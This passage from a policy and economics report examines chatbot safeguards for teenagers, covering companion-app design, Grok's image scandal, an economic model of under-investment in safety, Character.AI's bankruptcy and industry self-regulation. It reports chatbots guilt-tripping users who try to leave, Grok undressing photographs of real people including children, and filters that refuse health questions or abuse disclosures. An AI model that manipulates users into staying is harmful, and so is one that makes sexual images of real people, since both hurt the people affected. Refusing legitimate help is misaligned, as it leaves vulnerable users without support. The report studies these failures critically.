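The same filter would look good in a test made up of single requests.

On platforms where users write the characters, a character's description works like a system prompt written by a stranger. A company can search descriptions for sexual words, but "a jealous boyfriend who hates it when you leave" contains none, and staff cannot read tens of millions of descriptions. The company could instead limit users to a small list of approved characters, as Meta did for teenagers in 2025, but this would remove most of what makes these platforms popular.

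*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) uses the term "locks and blocks" for age gates and content filters, as distinct from measures that address the relationship between user and chatbot. Companion apps typically express affection, remember personal details and send messages first, and some offer romantic or sexual features. Filtering explicit words does not remove these features or stop users from becoming attached, which often happens after they start using an app for some practical purpose.

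Rules about a chatbot's relationship with its user can help, though SAFE-Teen suggests that they are harder to satisfy. With the teen-aware prompt, the failure rate for emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but most of the remaining replies met the criterion only partly, and 18% met it fully. Without the prompt, failures were 17.6 percentage points more common when a teenager declined outside help than when they accepted it. With the prompt, the gap shrank to 1.6 points. This is encouraging because teenagers who turn down other people's help are the most likely to rely on the chatbot.

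### OpenAI's plan for adult content

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI is not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after staff, advisers and investors pushed back (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). In September 2026 it still had no launch date, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

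Accounts of the reasons differ somewhat, though they could all be true. TechSpot reports that OpenAI wanted to refocus on other products. The *Financial Times*, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, describes concern that the feature could encourage unhealthy attachment and expose minors to sexual content. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides.

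The concern about minors seems the stronger of the two objections. If ChatGPT mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult now, the child gets a version that still refuses most explicit role-play. With an adult mode, the same mistake could give the child erotica on request. Requiring age verification would be safer than relying on age prediction, but a selfie check can still pass many 17-year-olds as adults.

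The evidence on attachment is more mixed. Fraser and colleagues argue that emotional bonds with chatbots are not inherently pathological, that most users know they are not talking to a person, and that companions often supplement human relationships. An adult could reasonably say that the risk is theirs to take, but waiting for research is also reasonable, because withdrawing a sexual companion can hurt people who have grown attached to it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app lacked effective age checks. The company then removed erotic role-play, and many users described their reaction as grief. The company later restored the feature for existing customers.

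### Grok's companions and images

While OpenAI hesitated, xAI gave Grok animated companions in July 2025, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character. xAI built gradual escalation into the design. Users earned affection points in conversation, and a high enough score unlocked more revealing clothes. Common Sense Media tested Grok on teenagers' accounts between November 2025 and January 2026 and reported that it produced sexually violent language even with its child mode switched on.

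A different failure began around the new year, when users of the social network X asked Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. Grok did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the figure for children is much less certain than the total.

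Age checks on users would have done little here, because the person harmed was the one in the photograph. Adults' freedom to choose what they read does not entitle them to make sexual pictures of a classmate or colleague. The safeguard needs to refuse such edits regardless of who asks, which makes it simpler than a safeguard for erotic text.

Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, who could still misuse it in the same ways. In mid-January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Grok kept adult features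 after these restrictions, and in March TechSpot still described it as famous for its Spicy mode and looser guardrails.

### When the limits block help

A safeguard can also fail by blocking too much. A 15-year-old may want to know whether a condom has expired, whether it is normal to bleed, or what counts as consent. OpenAI's rules treat refusing to answer such factual questions as a mistake, but a cautious classifier may still block them because of the words they contain.

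Tests of older web filters suggest how stricter limits on sexual content can also block health information. *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, 2002) tested filters at different settings. Moving from the least to the most restrictive settings raised the share of pornography blocked from 87% to 91%, and the share of health pages blocked from 1.4% to 24%. Even at the least restrictive settings, filters blocked about a tenth of the health pages found with some searches related to sexuality, including "condoms" and "gay".

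Language models handle context far better than those filters did, so the same numbers would not apply to a chatbot. But the trade-off remains, and it is most likely to hurt people who have few other places to ask. A crude filter might mistake a question about coming out for a sexual request. Some gay or transgender teenagers cannot safely ask their parents, and a feature that shows parents the topics of their chats could endanger these teenagers if its labels are specific enough to reveal the question.

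Disclosures of abuse are the hardest case. A girl who writes that her uncle touches her has sent a message about sex and a minor, which the strictest filter is designed to catch. If the chatbot answers that it cannot discuss sexual content involving minors, she may conclude that she has done something wrong. The SAFE-Teen criteria instead call for the chatbot to acknowledge what she said without blaming her, check whether she is in immediate danger and suggest a realistic way to get protection. It should also allow for the possibility that the adults at home are unsafe.

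Testers could check for both errors by pairing each request that a chatbot should decline with a similarly worded one that it should answer. One pair might be a request for sexual role-play with a teacher and a report of sexual messages from a teacher. The company would then publish how often its chatbot declined the first kind of request and how often it helped with the second, where a chatbot that avoids the subject would do badly.

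## Why companies may spend too little on safeguards

Safeguards differ so much between products that technical difficulty is unlikely to explain every failure. A company may know how to make its chatbot safer and still decide that the improvement isn't worth the money. Economists would expect this whenever the company pays for the safeguard and other people bear most of the harm.

### A simple model

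Suppose a company chooses a level of care, x, which covers all its spending on safeguards, from clinicians' time to human reviewers. Each unit of care costs 1, and the company's chatbot causes 100/(1 + x) in harm. The numbers are invented, but the units could be millions of dollars a year.

The first unit of care halves the harm, from 100 to 50, while the ninth reduces it only from 11.1 to 10. A company that had to pay for all the harm would stop at nine units, because a tenth would cost slightly more than the harm it prevented.

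Now suppose the company pays for only a quarter of the harm. At four units of care, a fifth would cost 1 and prevent 3.3 of harm, which is a bargain for society, but it would save the company only 0.8. The company therefore stops at four. If each unit of care also drives away customers worth 3 in revenue, it stops sooner still. In general, a company that pays a share s of the harm and loses r in revenue per unit of care minimises

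s × 100/(1 + x) + (1 + r)x,

so it chooses x = 10√(s/(1 + r)) − 1.

| The company's position | Care | Harm | Harm plus cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Pays for a quarter | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Pays for a quarter and loses 3 in revenue per unit of care | 1.5 | 40 | 41.5 |

The last column leaves out lost revenue, on the assumption that lost engagement is no loss to society. That seems fair if the safeguard cuts short a distressed teenager's fifth hour of role-play, but less fair to a widower who enjoys his evening conversations or a novelist whose chatbot now refuses to write a suicide scene. If users lose 3 in real value for every 3 the company loses in revenue, the ideal amount of care falls from 9 to 4, but the company still chooses 1.5.

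Users may also value a chatbot at more than they pay for it, as people on free accounts presumably do, so safeguards may destroy more value than the company loses in revenue. But 1.5 units of care would be the right amount only if each unit destroyed 15 of value, five times the lost revenue. The company therefore takes too little care under a wide range of assumptions, though nobody has measured how much value safeguards destroy.

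A company can also spend on the wrong kind of care, which is easy to miss if care is treated as a single quantity. A lawyer can point to a dangerous answer in a transcript much more easily than to a lack of warmth. Fear of liability may therefore push a company towards bare refusals, which do little for a person in crisis.

### Revenue that depends on time spent

Companion apps provide the clearest evidence that safeguards can reduce a company's revenue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 real farewells on these apps. In about two out of five, the chatbot responded with something that discouraged the user from leaving, such as a reproach or a hint about what they would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, the most effective of these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye up to 14-fold. People kept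 chatting mainly because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment had little effect.

The same tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, so a company that wants to keep its customers has some reason to avoid these tactics. But a product team that judges a change by next week's usage figures would see only the gain. The participants were not in crisis. Someone in crisis might call a friend after closing the app, so the delay would matter much more.

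Large companies have the same incentive. Meta was training its chatbots to start conversations so that more people would keep coming back, according to leaked documents cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation. An unprompted message could help, for example by checking on someone who talked about suicide the night before. But a company that chooses recipients by how likely they are to return will probably contact different people from one that chooses them by need.

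But more conversation does not always mean more profit. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that computing costs rise with every conversation. If a subscriber pays a flat monthly price, an extra hour of chat loses the company money unless it makes the subscriber more likely to renew. Advertising and in-app purchases tie revenue more closely to use. Character.AI introduced in-app advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, so it had more reason to keep people talking while families were suing it over their children's heavy use.

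It is hard to say how much revenue safeguards cost Character.AI. In 2026, the technology news site 404 Media described a backlash among the company's users, one of whom called the new model "lobotomized". By then the company had added content filters and age checks, but it had also filled the app with advertisements and replaced models that people liked. Any of these changes could have driven users away.

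### What customers can't see, and what they don't pay for

A customer can tell within minutes whether a chatbot is witty, but not how it will respond to a hint of suicide three months later, and most never find out. A company that raised its rate of good replies to such hints from 60% to 95% would therefore struggle to charge more for the improvement, particularly as a rival could make the same claim without doing the work. The problem is worse for a child's account, because the parent who would value the safeguard doesn't see the chats, and the child may prefer the product without it.

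American states accuse Character.AI of exploiting this ignorance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company marketed its platform as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". This is an allegation, and the company's internal records would be needed to establish what it knew and when. Parents can now compare chatbots using independent tests, but the results are scattered across technical papers and go out of date with each new model.

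Even well-informed customers would ignore some of the harm, because it falls on other people. When a teenager dies, the parents, siblings and classmates suffer a loss that the subscription price does not reflect. When Grok altered photographs to make people appear undressed, it gave users the images they had requested but harmed the people shown.

The law can shift some of this cost back to the company, but only if somebody learns what happened, sues and proves the chatbot was a cause. If half the affected families found the transcripts, half of those sued, and every suit recovered the full loss, the company would pay for a quarter of the harm, as in the model. Real companies may well pay for less. They also earn nothing extra when a chatbot helps somebody through a suicidal crisis, so they have too little reason to pay for good help.

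### Rivals with fewer limits

Competition makes it more expensive for one company to add safeguards alone, because some of the revenue it loses goes to its competitors. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers will move to less restricted chatbots, and cites as evidence the popularity of companion chatbots that offer romantic or sexual role-play.

If every company adopted the same limits, those users could not switch to a company with looser ones. Suppose the revenue lost per unit of care then fell from 3 to 1. A company that pays for a quarter of the harm would choose about 2.5 units of care instead of 1.5, and harm would fall from 40 to about 28, even though the company would still pay for only a quarter of it. This gives companies a reason to want common rules even if they would not adopt the same limits on their own.

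Switching also reduces the good that one careful company can do, because a teenager who moves to an app with weaker safeguards is still at risk. Companies that say strict limits would only send teenagers elsewhere have a point, though the argument also serves their interests. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors would have been a good test if researchers had followed a group of those teenagers to see whether they stopped using companion chatbots or just changed apps.

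### When a company cannot pay for the harm

In the model, making a company liable for all the harm solves the problem, but only if the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed companies that can't in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages a court might award against it. Since a court cannot collect more than the company has, a disaster that does damage worth ten times its assets costs the company no more than one that does damage equal to them.

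In the model, suppose the harm is a single $1 billion disaster whose yearly probability is 10% divided by (1 + x). The expected harm, in millions, is still 100/(1 + x). A company with $1 billion in assets would choose nine units of care. One with $250 million would choose four, even if it were liable for all the harm, because it could lose no more than $250 million. One with $10 million would take no care. Such a company also has little reason to buy liability insurance, as Shavell showed, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have paid.

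Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and its finances allow a partial test of the theory. The figures below come from its chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The monthly averages for 2026 are eight-month totals divided by eight.

| Character.AI | Millions of dollars a month |
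|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Peak revenue from subscriptions | 2.8 |
| Peak revenue from all sources | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

In 2025, the company spent nearly twice as much on computing each month as it earned in its best month. With roughly 20 million monthly users, that was about 50 cents per user, compared with 27 cents of revenue per user in the best month. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, so at least $2.5 million of the best month's revenue came from other sources, such as advertising.

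Safeguards did not cause Character.AI's bankruptcy. Legal costs contributed, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company describes its business as unsustainable even without them. Dismissing every employee, including all the safety staff, would have saved only $2.5 million a month. The ban on minors must have cost the company some money, but it probably didn't cause most of the shortfall. The attorneys general counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million American ones, or about 10%, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), though some children will have registered as adults.

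Character.AI could not have paid for a great deal of harm. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report, puts its assets at between $50 million and $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. That would have left at most about $50 million for new claims, and possibly nothing.

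The December auction suggests that the lower figure for assets was more accurate. Smirks and Pangs, a company that an investment firm had set up three weeks earlier, won the platform with a bid of $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The cash from both bids totals $44.7 million, less than the debts. The court would consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

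The buyers would not take on the lawsuits. The court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a proposed sale of the assets "free and clear" of claims. Wired reported that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could avoid taking on the lawsuits, according to Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*. In such sales, the claims normally attach to the proceeds instead, and a buyer who had to take on an unknown number of lawsuits would have offered less or nothing. Families who have not yet settled suffer mainly because there is so little money to share.

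Some may not even hear that they need to file a claim. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company does not regard its users as creditors and planned to tell them about the case through blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail. A bereaved parent is unlikely to see those posts or links.

None of this shows that Character.AI took less care because it expected never to pay damages. In 2023 it raised $150 million from investors who valued it at $1 billion, so its owners had a great deal to lose when Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer died within a year of that. But at the company's 2024 rate of spending, computing alone would have used up the $150 million in 11 months. Lawsuits take years, so a company that could have paid damages when the harm occurred can be out of money by the time a court rules. A company that may not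 survive the year also has less reason to invest in its reputation.

Other facts about Character.AI fit the theory less well. It had a much richer co-defendant in Google, settled five cases, and tightened its safeguards while losing money. The judgment-proof problem is probably more serious among small companion apps with few assets and no brand to protect, because a family that sued one might win and collect almost nothing.

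### What rewards safety

Chatbot companies do face commercial pressure over some safety failures. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025 over chatbots that imitated Disney characters. The complaint was chiefly about copyright, but No Film School's *Disney Sends Character.AI a Cease and Desist* quotes a passage that describes the chatbots as sometimes "harmful and dangerous to children" and damaging to Disney's reputation. The letter cited the test in which two campaign groups had logged hundreds of harmful interactions on children's accounts. An outside test can therefore matter even if no parent reads it, as long as a powerful business does. But Disney had leverage because it owned the characters, and a generic character such as "a jealous boyfriend" has no owner to apply the same pressure.

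Safety work also seems to have some resale value. Disney's licence covers Character.AI's training and safety code but not its users' data or finished models, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Disney also hired Karandeep Anand, whom Character.AI had made chief executive in 2025 partly to improve its reputation on safety. It is unclear from the $20 million price how much was for the safety code, and Disney plainly had other reasons to want the technology.

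Schools and businesses are probably more demanding customers than individuals because they sign contracts, can ask for test results before they buy, and employ someone who will have to answer for any harmful conversations with the product they chose. Advertisers don't want their brands next to a sexual conversation with a child. App stores can remove an app, which may be a worse threat to a small company than a lawsuit.

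These pressures are uneven, though. A bank that buys a customer service chatbot cares how it responds to the bank's customers, not how the developer's consumer app responds to lonely teenagers. An app store that takes a share of in-app purchases loses money when it removes a popular companion app. Companion apps, which did worst in the tests, sell mainly to individuals, so their developers face the least pressure from schools and businesses.

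A company's own staff and backers can also object, as they did before OpenAI shelved its plan for erotica. Some adults were asking for the product, and no law forced OpenAI to drop it. Large companies have also improved their safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests, for example, scores on conversations about suicide and self-harm rose sharply between two of its 2025 models.

This is roughly what the model predicts. A large company pays for more of the harm than a small one does, because it has assets that a court can reach and a brand that supports its other products. Grok is an exception, since it performed about as badly as the companions although its maker has plenty of money. Grok's looser limits are part of its appeal, which suggests that the revenue a company expects to lose from stricter limits can outweigh all the other factors.

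Legal pressure seems to have done more than customers did to make Character.AI add safeguards. After families sued, the company added pop-ups that pointed users to mental health resources. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports that the ban on minors' open-ended chats followed many lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. Defenders of the voluntary approach can fairly reply that the company acted before any court ordered it to. But if the prospect of higher legal costs led it to take more care, it had probably been taking too little.

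### Too little effort, or too hard a problem

A bad score alone does not show whether a company neglected a problem or tried and failed to solve it. A delay in adding an inexpensive fix is better evidence of neglect. A pop-up with a helpline number requires no advance in machine learning, so technical difficulty cannot explain why Character.AI added one only after the lawsuits. In SAFE-Teen, an added prompt cut failures on acute harm by a third, and writing a prompt costs almost nothing. However, the test bypassed the companies' own apps, where some of them may already use similar prompts.

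Failures that persist across companies and resist cheap fixes seem more likely to reflect technical difficulty than underspending. For example, the added prompt made no difference when simulated teenagers only hinted at suicide. But when signs of distress were scattered through a conversation, Claude Opus 5 usually met the Oxford standard and GPT-5.5 almost never did. The task was clearly possible in 2026, which may weaken any claim by OpenAI that it was too difficult. It is unknown what OpenAI would have had to spend or give up to match Claude's result.

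Companies also decide how much computing power to use for each reply. Muse Spark failed less often when it reasoned for longer. If a company knew this was true of its own chatbot but chose shorter reasoning for free accounts to save money, that would be a clear case of under-investment. A company would have a good defence for the shorter setting if it had tried the longer one and found no improvement, or found that distressed users gave up waiting.

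The best evidence is in the companies' own files. The most useful records would show each safeguard a company considered, its expected cost, its expected effects on failures and on the time users spend with the chatbot, and what the company decided. They would help distinguish a company that spends too little, repeatedly rejecting cheap, effective safeguards because they reduce use, from one that faces a hard problem and has paid for many promising ideas that failed in trials. Companies have no reason to publish such records, but a court can order companies to hand them over.

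Even without companies' internal files, outsiders could investigate whether low spending or technical limits hold safeguards back. When a new law or court ruling suddenly changes some companies' incentives, researchers could run the same hidden test every month on those companies' chatbots and on chatbots from unaffected companies. If the affected companies improved sharply within weeks while the others kept to their usual pace, they could have done better earlier. If they spent much more and hardly improved, the limit was technical. The test would have to include harmless questions and conversations with people who need someone to talk to more than a hotline, so that chatbots that refused too much would not be counted as improved.

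## What companies have promised and done without being forced

Chatbot companies have made many safety promises that no law required at the time. This is self-regulation, in which companies or their associations set and enforce the rules. The promises take several forms, which differ mainly in whether outsiders can check them and whether the company faces consequences for breaking them.

### Who writes the rule and who checks it

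| Form | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour rules | The company | The company, and outsiders as far as they can test | The company retrains the model or rewrites the rule |
| Safety blueprint | The company, often with advisers | Usually nobody | Usually nothing |
| Joint standard | Several companies or an association | The association, if its members let it | Whatever the members agreed, at most expulsion |
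| Expert council | The members advise, the company decides | The members, from what the company shows them | Members can object or resign |
| App-store rating | The developer, by answering the store's questions | The store | A higher age rating or removal |
| Outside testing | The tester | The tester | Bad publicity, unless a contract or law adds more |

Behaviour rules are probably the most useful of these, because testers can show when a company breaks a specific rule. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a blueprint. OpenAI hoped lawmakers would draw on its November 2025 blueprint when writing safety standards for teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025). OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* likewise offers policymakers five pillars to consider.

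A third document, OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, concerns sexual exploitation rather than teenagers' ordinary chats. It recommends updating the law on AI-generated abuse images, improving companies' reports to investigators and building safeguards into models. The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah welcomed it but added that a voluntary framework depends on specific commitments and on the industry's willingness to be held accountable for them. By that standard, the blueprint is closer to a policy proposal than a commitment.

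Joint standards could be firmer than individual companies' promises. ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes age checks for all users, recommends in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that industry coalitions agree on baseline rules for emotional dependency and for escalating self-harm cases. Such rules would help careful companies only if their laxer rivals joined too.

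OpenAI's expert council has little power over the company's decisions. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) credits members with helping the company choose which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents, but states that OpenAI remains responsible for its own decisions. In January 2026, the council unanimously opposed the plan for erotica in ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had already told the members it would go ahead. It shelved the plan in March, but staff and investors had also objected, so it is hard to know how much the council's opposition influenced the decision.

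App-store ratings are a weak safeguard because they describe the app and do not establish the user's age. In mid-2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, questioned four companion services (Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI) about their practices. All four relied on store ratings or self-declared ages. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff or moderators.

### What was happening when companies acted

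| Date | Company's step | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI limits sexual dialogue with minors | Sewell Setzer's mother sues the same day |
| April 2025 | Meta blocks minors from user-made characters on Instagram | Two press investigations within four days |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces age prediction | Bereaved parents testify in the Senate the same day |
| 14 October 2025 | OpenAI introduces its expert council | California's governor had signed a companion chatbot law the day before |
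| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the removal of minors from open-ended chat | Senators had announced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors the day before |
| 6 November 2025 | OpenAI publishes its teen safety blueprint | The Senate bill and the Raine family's lawsuit are pending |
| January 2026 | Meta announces a pause in teenagers' access to its characters | A federal inquiry into seven companies, Meta among them |
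| January 2026 | xAI stops Grok editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes | Two countries have blocked Grok, and Britain's regulator is investigating |
| 8 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its Child Safety Blueprint | A federal child-safety bill had appeared the month before |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Nearly 100 state chatbot bills |

Some of these pairs are surely more than coincidence. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that Character.AI's first changes came on the day of the lawsuit. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* points out that the company's announcement did not mention the case, but that its message of condolence to the family linked to the announcement. 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio* describes a block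 that appeared on the same day as the site's investigation into Instagram's therapy characters.

Still, timing alone is weak evidence, because there were so many bills, hearings and lawsuits in these two years that almost any announcement would have fallen within days of one. The reasons a company gives are more informative. Character.AI, for example, cited questions from regulators when it removed minors.

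The Australian case comes closer to isolating the effect of pressure. In October 2025, eSafety sent the four companion services notices that required them to answer questions but not to change their products. Character.AI then introduced age assurance for Australian users, Chai put its chats behind a subscription, Nomi promised better age checks and Chub AI withdrew from the country. The notices seem to have been enough to prompt these responses, though the companies also knew that binding codes were coming, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

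Anthropic perhaps has the strongest claim to have acted voluntarily. It bars minors from Claude and was not among the seven companies in the federal inquiry. But it earns most of its money from businesses, so it loses little revenue by turning teenagers away. It is harder to tell whether Google adopted its stricter filters for minors voluntarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation treats Google's child-safety features as largely voluntary, but Google was a defendant in the Character.AI lawsuits and its parent company was one of the seven in the inquiry.

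Most of these steps were voluntary in the narrow sense that no court or statute had ordered them. Calling them voluntary is misleading if it implies that the companies would have acted without outside scrutiny. "Early" is often more accurate, though not for xAI, which acted on Grok's images only after the harm was public.

### Character.AI turns minors away

Character.AI took the most drastic of these measures when it barred minors from open-ended chats. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November 2025. Until then, the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day, and lower the limit as the date approached. They could still make stories and videos with the characters.

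The company said it had faced questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This implies that better filters would not have been enough.

The ban also went further than New York's companion chatbot law, which took effect that November, and California's, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Neither law bars minors from companion chatbots. ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous* describes them as requiring measures such as crisis referrals and reminders that the user is talking to AI. The company put its ban in place within a month, while Congress was still debating one.

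It is less clear whether the company kept the promise. Its head of safety engineering told the ABA Journal that removals began in the United States in November and later extended to other countries, and eSafety reports that the under-18 service no longer has a chat function. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the platform, says the platform's age limits are easy to evade with a false birth date. The study's evidence that minors still get in is anecdotal, and nobody has published a count of how many stayed.

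The ban, which gave teenagers just under four weeks to adjust, also had drawbacks for them. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, called it a good first step but told Nolan that Character.AI had not addressed how suddenly losing its characters might affect children who had come to depend on them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, reports that some users favoured limits such as blocking sexual material but experienced a total cut-off as the loss of a way to cope. They wanted alternatives and time to adjust.

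Character.AI's chief executive hoped the move would lead other companies to raise their standards. Three months later, Meta paused its own characters for teenagers. But the law firm CMS reports that several smaller developers set up services to attract the displaced teenagers and advertised them on social media. It says such services are generally far less safe. CMS does not say how many teenagers moved to them, so the net effect on teenagers' safety is unknown.

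A voluntary ban can also end when the company changes hands. Whoever runs the platform after the bankruptcy sale could let minors back in, unless a law, a settlement or the terms of the sale prevents it.

### Half of the White House commitments

The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises concerns commitments broader than chatbot safeguards. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined a year later. Neither Character.AI nor xAI signed.

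Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, Meta scored 66.7%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%.

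Americans for Responsible Innovation overstates the finding when it cites this work as showing that companies followed only half of their commitments. A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Some may have kept their commitments without publicizing it.

Other choices in the scoring favoured the companies. Several earned full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they had no models that produce either. Without the four indicators on labelling, the average would be about 47%. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the promises changed. For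 example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have wanted to advertise that anyway.

For children who use chatbots, the vagueness of the commitments matters more than the companies' average score. "Protecting children" was one phrase in one commitment, and Wang and colleagues doubted whether anything so broad was meaningful. OpenAI earned the point for it and had the highest total score. Adam Raine died less than four months after the period the study covers. The commitments did not mention suicide, so the score doesn't show that OpenAI misled anyone, but it would not have helped a parent choose a chatbot.

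Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, suited to the company and open to public checking. Character.AI's promise to end open-ended chat for minors by a set date was precise, but the public could only partly check it without data on who remained. OpenAI's aim of alerting parents within an hour is also precise, but only OpenAI knows how often it meets that target. Safety features may also not work well once released. Engadget cites a Cybersafety Research Center test of 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, in which 51 either did not work as described or were difficult to use.

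### Video game ratings

Older industries have longer records of self-regulation. The American video game industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994 under threat of legislation, after Senate hearings the year before on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Publishers submit their games' content to the board, which assigns an age rating and can fine publishers that hide content.

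For years, the ratings did little to stop sales to children. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops to buy games rated for people aged 17 and over. In 2000, 85% of them succeeded. The figure fell to 42% in 2006 and to 13% in the survey published in 2011, lower than the rates for music or films on DVD.

The rating system existed throughout, so it alone cannot explain the improvement. Shops had begun to ask for identification, and the commission kept testing them and publishing the results. Sellers also had power over game makers. Console makers required a rating, and large retailers would not stock unrated or adults-only games. When a hidden sex scene was discovered in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* in 2005, the board changed the game's rating to adults only and major chains stopped selling it.

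The game ratings were less reliable than the retailers' age checks. Haninger and Thompson (2004), in *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, played 81 games and found that 48% contained material that could have warranted a content warning the board had not given. A chatbot would be even harder to rate, because it produces new content in every conversation and its maker can change the model overnight. App stores could enforce ratings as the retailers did, but somebody would have to keep testing them, as teenage shoppers tested the retailers.

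### Children's privacy programmes

The second case had more legal backing but worse results. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts the data that online services may collect from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission treats a company as complying with the law if it joins a private programme whose rules the commission has approved and follows those rules. This is co-regulation, in which industry writes the detailed rules and a public authority approves and enforces them.

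The programmes earn fees from the companies they check, and a strict one risks losing members to a lenient one. In 2014, the commission accused TRUSTe, which ran one of the programmes, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised for companies that displayed its privacy seals. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. The commission first removed a programme from its approved list in 2021, two decades after it began approving them. It had warned that this programme, run by Aristotle, might not be monitoring its members properly.

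For *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) ran 5,855 popular free Android apps for children and recorded what data left the phone. Most of the apps potentially violated the law, and the researchers saw no clear sign that certification led to better privacy.

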